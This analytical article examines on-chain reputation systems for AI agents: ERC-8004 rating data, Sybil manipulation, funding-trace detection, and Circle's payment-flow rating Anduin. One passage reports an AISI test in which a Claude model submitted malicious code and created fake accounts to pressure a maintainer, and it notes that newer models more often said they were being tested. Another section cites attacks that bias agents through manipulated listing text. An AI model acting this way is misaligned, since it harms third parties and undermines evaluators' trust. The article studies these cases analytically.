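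In an earlier draft, a reviewer also needed signed permission from the rated agent. De Rossi and colleagues warned that this would only partly prevent spam, since Sybil attacks could still inflate the reputations of fake agents. An agent could also have withheld permission from a dissatisfied customer. The version now in use drops the requirement, so critics can post reviews, but so can anyone else. The standard's stated contribution is publishing ratings in a common format, and its authors expect others to build systems that judge the reviewers.

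### Mostly empty registrations

Xiong and colleagues collected the records of three networks from their launch to 13 May 2026: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, and Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. They also retrieved the files the records pointed to and examined payments made through x402, a protocol agents use to pay for online services. The figures here come from the October 2026 version of the study and differ slightly from those in earlier versions.

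| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The percentages count agents that declare a service, whether or not it works, although the study's summary calls these services "live". The share with a working service could therefore be even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never had a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain most agents had one, but about half of all registrations there used the same description of a trading agent.

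An empty registration may be genuine, since some companies register agents in bulk for their customers. One account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different wallets. Still, a requester can't hire an agent that has no file. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little activity.

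Many of these empty registrations have ratings. Across the three networks, only about 15% of rated agents had a valid file that listed a service, and 11,800 rated agents on Base had no file. Xiong and colleagues checked the files at the end of the period, so some agents may have offered a service when they received their ratings.

The table's ratings add up to 155,300, but Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, cite the study as reporting fewer than 4,000 in total. They may have mistaken the number of reviewers, 3,767, for the number of ratings, though Ethereum's 3,058 ratings would also fit their figure. A forum post, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, reports about 194,000 ratings across more than 23 blockchains, so 4,000 is far too low for the system as a whole.

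The registry has also grown since the study ended. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agents by October. The study covers the system's first few months, and later users may behave differently.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for treating an agent's average rating as a sign of trustworthiness: the ratings must be comparable, hard for a few reviewers to distort, based on real dealings, and more costly to manipulate than the manipulation is worth. They tested the plain average of all ratings, which the standard warns against using. The standard's summary function requires users to list the reviewers whose ratings they want to include. This protects users who already know which reviewers to trust, but a newcomer must first work out whom to trust, as must anyone choosing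 EigenTrust's pre-trusted nodes.

Ratings are comparable only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. The registry mixes marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and sums of money. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of these recorded revenue. If an agent received 4 out of 5 for quality, 1 for being reachable and 1,600 for its revenue in dollars, its average would be a meaningless 535. Comparing only ratings with the same tag does not always solve the problem. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, so reviewers probably used two scales.

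The unlimited range also lets one reviewer set an agent's average to almost any number. To move the average of *n* ratings to a chosen target, the reviewer submits

value = (*n* + 1) × target − *n* × current average.

If an agent has nine ratings that average 60, one more rating of 360 raises the average to 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would lower its average to zero.

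Quicknode's website ignores values outside the range from 0 to 100, which blocks this attack. An attacker limited to ratings of 100 would need 27 of them to raise the agent with nine ratings from 60 to 90. But most agents have far fewer ratings. The average rated agent had two on Ethereum, about seven on BNB Smart Chain and about four on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that on every network, one rating of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's score to 90, their threshold for trust.

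Few ratings come with evidence of real dealings. Between 98.7% and 100% of the records on each network included neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues checked each reviewer's wallet on Base for any payment of the type x402 uses. They found none for 93.8% of reviewers, who had written 94.9% of the ratings. Most ratings therefore did not come from x402 customers, but a reviewer can have other grounds for a rating. For example, a monitoring service does not need to buy anything from an agent to check whether it responds.

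Manipulation is also very cheap. A reviewer pays only the network's transaction fee, so the median cost of pushing an agent past the threshold was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of the attack, and the mean was $16.74. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain. The income figures also leave out the many agents with no traceable payments, and promoting an agent that nobody hires might gain an attacker nothing.

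Comparing scores across networks gives another reason to doubt them. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. If both sets of ratings measured quality, agents that did well on one network should usually have done well on the other. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. This may be partly because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to compare.

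### Tracing reviewers to a common source of money

A new wallet is empty, so someone has to fund it before it can pay a transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. If A first funded B and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also linked reviewers on different networks if the same account had funded them. They flagged reviewers with a shared source as suspected Sybils, then recalculated the scores without their ratings.

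| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Ethereum lost far fewer scores because its flagged reviewers wrote fewer than three ratings each on average, while the others wrote about eleven. Across the three networks, about 28,400 of the 34,461 rated agents had no ratings left.

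The method can flag innocent people because cryptocurrency exchanges often pay many customers from one account. Two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange could therefore appear to be partners. Tracing money through several steps can spread this mistake to everyone those customers later funded. To reduce false positives, Xiong and colleagues ignored funding from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), since many unrelated people may use the same one. But exchanges can also pay from ordinary accounts, and the researchers describe no other safeguard and give no error rate. They say in the abstract that the flagged reviewers show coordinated Sybil behaviour, but when describing the method they more cautiously call the groups "candidate" campaigns.

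Ignoring smart contracts can also hide real coordination. In a separate check on Base, Xiong and colleagues found 80 wallets that one operator had funded through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards. Eighty independent customers would be unlikely to behave so uniformly, but the funding rule alone would not have connected the wallets.

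The ratings with proof of payment raise another doubt about the flags. On Base, 770 ratings included such a proof, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worthless as a sign of honesty because the registry doesn't verify them. However, 669 of the 770 cited a payment code that matched a real transaction, and at least 612 of those came from flagged reviewers. These reviewers may have copied other people's payment codes or bought services from their own agents, or the method may have flagged real customers.

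### What the flagged reviewers may have wanted

Some flagged groups look like attempts to promote particular agents. On Ethereum, one account had funded nine reviewers who wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were scores of 100. Flagged reviewers had rated 26% of all rated agents on Ethereum, but 81% of those with a declared service. Where these service agents also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised their scores by a median of 15.9 points. One would expect this pattern if owners were trying to win customers.

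The pattern on BNB Smart Chain is harder to explain as promotion. A single account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the network's total, and 73% of these ratings gave a score of 70. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged reviewers lowered the median score by 9.1 points. The reviewers could have been attacking rivals, but a company that rates agents automatically from several wallets could produce the same records.

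Among rated agents on Base, flagged reviewers had rated 94% of those with a service and 98.5% of those with no file. Someone trying to cheat has little reason to promote an agent that nobody can hire. The ledger doesn't show the wallet operators' motives, but they might have been testing software, making a platform look busy or hoping for the rewards that some blockchain projects give to active wallets.

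A requester can discount some of these ratings without knowing the motive. If one company controls 20 wallets, their ratings are not 20 independent opinions, even if the company is honest. Motive matters more when deciding whether to punish someone, for example by confiscating their stake. A shared source of money would be weak grounds for punishment.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard. Each would fix a real fault, but most leave an attacker another way in.

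| Problem | Proposed repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Empty registrations | A standard test of whether an agent is live, with inactive ones hidden from search | A live agent can still do poor work |
| Mixed scales | Fixed units and ranges for each tag, and one standard overall rating | Reviewers can lie on any scale |
| Averages that one reviewer can move | A median or trimmed mean, with a limit on each reviewer's influence | An attacker can use more wallets |
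| Ratings without evidence | Proof of a completed payment or task | An owner can hire its own agent |
| Cheap manipulation | A stake, or more weight for reviewers who have paid more | Someone must detect the lie, or the payments may go back to the payer |
| Groups of Sybils | Limits on the influence of wallets with the same funder | An attacker can fund wallets from separate sources |

A limit on ratings per reviewer would immediately stop repeat ratings like those on Base, where one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Using the median rating would help less on BNB Smart Chain and Base, because flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of the ratings there and a median is unreliable when most ratings are dishonest. Requiring payment would make false ratings more expensive, but would also exclude monitoring services that never buy anything.

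Xiong and colleagues also advise against letting agents carry their scores from one network to another until each network has made its own ratings reliable. Otherwise, an attacker could build a false reputation in the network where that is easiest and use it in all the others.

### Whether agents rate each other

EigenTrust and similar methods are useful here only if agents also rate each other. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, posted on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch, OB-David looked for such ratings on Ethereum between 29 January and 9 June 2026. Nearly all ratings came from ordinary accounts, and agents rarely rated other agents.

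Of about 34,300 agents in the analysis, 95% had no reviewers. Among the 1,652 that had any, 89% had only one. A requester could average the ratings but would have few chains of trust to follow, because agents seldom rated each other.

OB-David interprets the results as a sign that people rather than agents still drive the system. The data cannot establish this, because a program can operate an ordinary account as easily as a person can. In their earlier draft, De Rossi and colleagues ask agents to rate from the wallets listed in their registrations but do not require it, so an agent could use another wallet and look like any other account.

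Forum members who replied to the analysis pointed out that agents may work together and judge each other without recording it on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation, especially on Ethereum, where high fees discourage people from recording small interactions. Agents used Base much more than Ethereum, so agent-to-agent ratings, though rare on Ethereum, may not be rare on other networks.

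### One owner or one model behind many accounts

The ERC-8004 records show wallets but not who owns them. Data on both accounts and owners is rare, but it was available for Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and vote on each other's posts. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Owning several agents isn't dishonest, but if the average owner's agents all voted the same way, that person's opinion would count 88 times.

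A model can also create false accounts itself. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a cybersecurity test it had run in July. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access and lacked its usual cyber safeguards. According to the institute, the incident caused no harm.

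The institute could investigate the model's behaviour by repeating the scenario, but nobody can do that with the wallets in a public registry. The model attacked just as often when the researchers told it the target was a real person unconnected with the test. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave differently in ordinary use.

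The test conditions were unusual, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents create fake accounts elsewhere. It does show that a person no longer has to run each false identity. The attack costs that Xiong and colleagues calculated cover only transaction fees. Making many accounts look like different people would once have added labor costs, but a capable model can now do much of that work.

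### Whether anyone relied on the scores

A false rating does harm only if someone acts on it. Xiong and colleagues write that most users of the registry do not filter out unreliable reviewers, but the records the researchers collected show only who wrote ratings. Software outside the blockchain can look up a score for free without leaving a trace on the ledger. The records therefore can't show whether some requesters hired agents because of false scores or everyone ignored the scores.

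Payments could provide indirect evidence of whether requesters trust the ratings. If they do, an agent's income should tend to rise after it receives good ones. But several agents can share a wallet, and some payments go through an intermediary. Of the 669 ratings on Base with a traceable payment code, 668 cited payments to a single shared account that holds the money until the work is done. The payment records do not show which agent each customer was hiring.

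Even if a researcher could match payments to agents, income that rose with ratings would not prove that the ratings had attracted customers. OB-David found that more active agents tended to have better reputations, and suggests that agents with more customers have more chances to be rated.

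## Ratings built from payment records

Faking a rating under ERC-8004 costs only a transaction fee, while buying something from an independent seller costs at least its price. Anduin, a rating system that Ramji and colleagues developed at Circle Research, therefore infers reputation from payments agents have already made. Agents don't write reviews or put down deposits. Circle Research is part of Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents use for most of these payments.

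### How an x402 payment works

The payments run through x402. An agent asks a server for something, such as a stock price or a web search. The server answers with 402, a long-unused web code meaning "Payment Required", and states the price, the currency and the address to pay. According to Cloudflare's *x402*, the agent then signs a payment and repeats its request, without opening an account. In the sequence in Coinbase's *How it works*, a service called a facilitator checks the payment, the server does the work, the facilitator settles the payment, and the server sends the result.

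The blockchain shows who paid whom, how much and when, but not whether the result arrived or was any good. Ramji and colleagues collected records of 66.1 million of these payments, made on 16 blockchains over 157 days between March and August 2026. In total, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent.

### From a familiar provider to a new one

Suppose agent A buys stock prices from provider P. Agent B, another customer of P, also buys company filings from provider Q. Anduin can then suggest Q to A by following the three-step route from A to P to B to Q. Without such a route, Q gets no rating from A's standpoint.

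Anduin uses both the number of customers that link P and Q and the amount of money that passed at each step, usually over the previous 90 days. The simplest rule would count only the customers, much as online shops recommend what other customers bought, but an attacker could manipulate that count by creating many wallets, each making a tiny payment to P and another to the attacker's own provider.

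Starting from A's own purchases avoids the need for a list of trusted accounts. In *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, Shi and Joo (2025) had already proposed treating x402 payments as endorsements, but their method, TraceRank, needs starting reputations from elsewhere, such as an account's trading record. A service's score depends on a weighted average of its payers' scores, so payments from many new wallets can't raise it but, by the published formula, can lower it. In their example, 50 reputable customers pay a service $5,000 in total. If each paid $100 and the service has no starting reputation, a rival could halve its score by sending it 333 one-dollar payments from new wallets. Shi and Joo report no tests. Under Anduin, an extra payment can never reduce the recipient's score.

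### Three flow ratings

Anduin treats each payment total as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from the buyer to the candidate. In an example from Ramji and colleagues, A has paid P $4. B has paid $8 to P and $8 to Q, and another customer, C, has paid $1 to each. The three ratings differ in how they treat A's $4.

| Rating | Treatment of A's $4 | Score for Q |
|---|---|---|
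| Max-flow | B and C share it | 4 |
| Summed flow | B and C each get a copy | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Amplified flow | B and C share two pooled copies, $8 in all | 8 |

Under max-flow, the $4 pipe out of A limits the score of every candidate reached through it. No candidate can score more than A's total past spending, so several often tie at the top, as they did for 78% of buyers in the tests. Ansley Post, Vijit Shah and Alan Mislove used max-flow in 2011 to judge whether a single proposed deal was risky. Ties don't matter for that purpose, but ranking hundreds of candidates requires finer distinctions.

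Summed flow considers each customer separately. B's route can carry $4, the smallest of $4, $8 and $8, and C's can carry $1. If A and B had paid several of the same providers, the rating would add up the smaller of their two payments to each one, then cap the total at the amount B paid Q.

Amplified flow multiplies A's payment to P by the number of customers who have paid both P and Q, which raises it from $4 to $8. The pipes through B and C could carry $9 in total, but A's pipe limits the flow to $8. Unlike summed flow, this rating lets B use any pooled capacity that C doesn't use.

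### Why more identities don't help

Suppose an attacker owns provider X and any number of wallets but controls none of the providers that A already pays. Suppose also that no honest customer has ever paid X. We can then show in a few steps that X's score is limited.

1. Every route from A to X passes through a customer that has paid X. Since no honest customer has, all of these customers are the attacker's wallets.
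2. Each of those wallets must also have paid one of A's known providers, and the pipe between them is only as wide as that payment.
3. Together, these pipes are as wide as the attacker's total payments to A's known providers.
4. Everything that reaches X must cross them, so X's score can't exceed that total.

This is the cut argument applied to money, and it holds for all three ratings. Copying or multiplying A's payments increases the capacity at the start of each route, but not on the links from the known providers to the attacker's wallets. If the attacker spends $100, X scores at most 100, whether one wallet pays it all or a thousand wallets pay ten cents each. The wallets' payments to X cost almost nothing, because the attacker receives the money.

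The theorem limits the score but doesn't limit the rank. If the best honest candidate scores 8, the attacker can overtake it by paying a little over $8 under summed or amplified flow, even if A is about to spend thousands. Payments to a popular provider also raise X's score with many of that provider's customers at once.

### Predicting the next purchase

To measure accuracy, Ramji and colleagues built the graph from payments made in the 90 days before 21 June 2026, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 made any payment in those 30 days. Only 813 of these could serve as test cases, because they paid a new provider that had at least two earlier customers. These buyers had an average of 381 candidate providers each.

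The researchers added a fake provider and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to raise it to a given rank. The table gives this cost for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking rule | Actual next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
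| Max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow and the count of shared customers both predict well, since picking candidates at random would put the right one first about 0.3% of the time. Their results differ by about three buyers. Amplified flow's advantage is that capturing first place costs 23 times as much as it does with the count of shared customers. That cost is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent.

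An attacker can target a single buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, almost a third of the total, and taking first place on that buyer's list costs $291. The attacker would recover this by diverting 2.3% of an equal amount of spending. If the ratings count shared customers instead, first place on the same list costs only $1.86.

Reaching the top 25 for every buyer costs $554, or 68 cents per buyer. A top-25 place may be enough if agents take a shortlist from the ranking and then compare prices or descriptions. Search in Coinbase's x402 directory, for example, returns up to 20 results.

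### Fees and weights

The costs in the table assume that every payment carries a fee of 1.7 cents, which the rating counts as part of the amount paid. The formula assumes that the attacker always pays this fee. In practice the facilitator pays the blockchain's charge, and Coinbase, which runs a large facilitator, bills sellers $0.001 per transaction after the first 1,000 each month. An attacker buying from an honest provider might therefore spend one cent and get credit for 2.7 cents. If it could do this on every purchase, first place would cost about $3,060 instead of $8,259. Counting only the dollars paid would remove this discount with little loss of accuracy, since amplified flow still ranked the right provider first for 22.5% of buyers.

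Other weights predicted slightly better, but Ramji and colleagues calculated no attack costs for them. Taking the logarithm of each total, so that large payments count for less, raised the figure to 23.6%. But it also lets a buyer gain weight by splitting a payment across wallets. One wallet that pays $100 gets a weight of 4.6, while 100 wallets that pay $1 each get a total of 69. Counting the number of days on which a buyer paid a provider gave 25.5%. The researchers regard the waiting time as a real obstacle to attackers, but 90 wallets that pay on one day count as much as one wallet that pays on 90 days.

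### Attacks outside the proof

A buyer's next purchase is a doubtful measure of quality. The buyer may have chosen the provider because it was cheap or appeared first in a directory, and may have regretted the choice. About half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment. Some of these buyers may have needed the service only once and others may have been disappointed, but Anduin counts the payment in either case as evidence in the provider's favour.

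Ramji and colleagues' proof assumes that if an honest customer has paid a provider, the provider must have given genuine service. This assumption has the same weakness, because under x402 the customer authorises payment before it sees the result. A cheated customer's payment therefore opens a route to the provider just as a satisfied customer's would. A provider can also serve its first customers well and cheat later ones, keeping the routes it earned honestly until they drop out of the look-back period.

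The other assumption, that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers, matters even more for the two most accurate flow ratings. Suppose A once paid $1 to a provider that the attacker owns. The attacker can send $1 from each of 1,000 wallets to that provider and another $1 from each to X, and keep all the money. Max-flow still limits these routes to the $1 that A paid. Summed and amplified flow count that dollar again for each wallet, so X scores 1,000. At 1.7 cents a payment, the 2,000 payments would cost $34.

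An attacker may not find it difficult to win one small purchase. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes tests in which manipulated listing text biased agents' choice of server by up to 71.8%, and five fake identities biased it by up to 60.2%. Ramji and colleagues simulated only attackers that add wallets and payments, so their cost estimates don't cover this combination of tactics. Their model also treats money paid to honest providers as lost, although the attacker receives services it might use or resell.

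New buyers get no ratings because they have no known providers to start from. One payment is enough to start getting ratings, but every route then depends on that first provider. New providers remain unrated until a customer of a known provider pays them. An honest new provider could get rated sooner by making the same purchases an attacker would, which amounts to paying for advertising.

### Payments between linked wallets

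Many x402 payments may not be ordinary purchases. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments on the Base network over 280 days ending in June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within clusters of wallets that shared a funding source or showed similar signs of a connection. The remaining 15% went to a recipient with no detected link to the payer.

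In the largest cluster, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the account that had funded the wallets. A company that manages wallets for its customers could produce a similar pattern, so Ling and colleagues don't call this fraud, but such payments still can't count as independent endorsements.

Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself but describe no filter for linked wallets. Some of the "choices" Anduin predicted may therefore have been transfers one operator had scheduled. The extent is unclear because much of the circular activity occurred in late 2025, before Anduin's data begin.

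Anduin also needs providers to share customers. Ling and colleagues found that a typical pair of the 40 largest recipients on Base had no payers in common. Each of the 813 test buyers had hundreds of candidates, so these buyers may have been unusually well connected.

### Lists, credentials and paid evaluators

Anduin's alternatives cost different amounts and certify different things.

| Approach | Main cost | What it certifies |
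|---|---|---|
| Curated list | Reviewers' time | The seller passed the list owner's checks |
| Identity credential | Verifying a person | A real person stands behind the agent |
| Paid evaluator | A fee for each job | One evaluator accepted this piece of work |
| Anduin | Computing the ratings | Customers of a familiar provider have paid this one |

Circle's *Agent Marketplace* is a curated list of more than 600 services. Circle reviews each submission, screens the seller's wallet against sanctions lists and checks that the service responds, but these checks don't establish that its answers are right. Ramji and colleagues also class Coinbase's directory as curated, but *Introducing Agentic.Market* (Prince and Organ, 2026) describes 70 curated options among thousands of services, most of which the directory adds automatically when it detects a payment. The directory's search results depend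 partly on the number of recent calls and the number of different payers, which a seller can inflate using its own wallets.

An identity credential limits how many accounts one person can use. World's AgentKit lets an agent prove that it is backed by a unique person without revealing that person's identity, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The search company Exa uses it to give each verified person 100 free requests a month, shared among all their agents, as Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains. This stops people from claiming the offer repeatedly, but a verified person can still run a poor service.

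Only a paid evaluator examines the work itself. In *ERC-8183*, a draft standard by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), the client puts its payment into escrow. Once the provider submits its work, only the evaluator can approve or reject it. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, the client gets its money back. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes and that the standard offers no appeal.

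Evaluation is also too expensive for most x402 purchases. Ramji and colleagues give $1 as an example of a minimum charge, which is 100 times the median payment. A buyer could afford a percentage fee, but 5% of a cent would be too little to pay someone to read an answer. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one evaluation service reports switching to a fixed fee for small jobs. A buyer could instead have an evaluator check one call in a thousand, which at $1 a check would add 10% to the cost of one-cent calls. For a $500 data analysis, $1 would be negligible, though a competent evaluation would probably cost more.

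### Circle's interest in the result

Circle would benefit if payments became the standard evidence of reputation, because sellers would have another reason to accept USDC. Circle's interest doesn't affect the proofs, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to examine the researchers' comparisons closely. The researchers give usage counts only partial credit as a sign of quality because the counts measure popularity, yet they give Anduin full credit even though it also relies on what other customers bought.

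Cheaper payment methods could also remove the records that Anduin needs. Circle offers a service that combines many small x402 payments and records only the net amounts on the blockchain, and Coinbase's facilitator can settle thousands of payments in one transaction. If the blockchain no longer shows each purchase, a rating system would have to get the details from the companies that process the payments.
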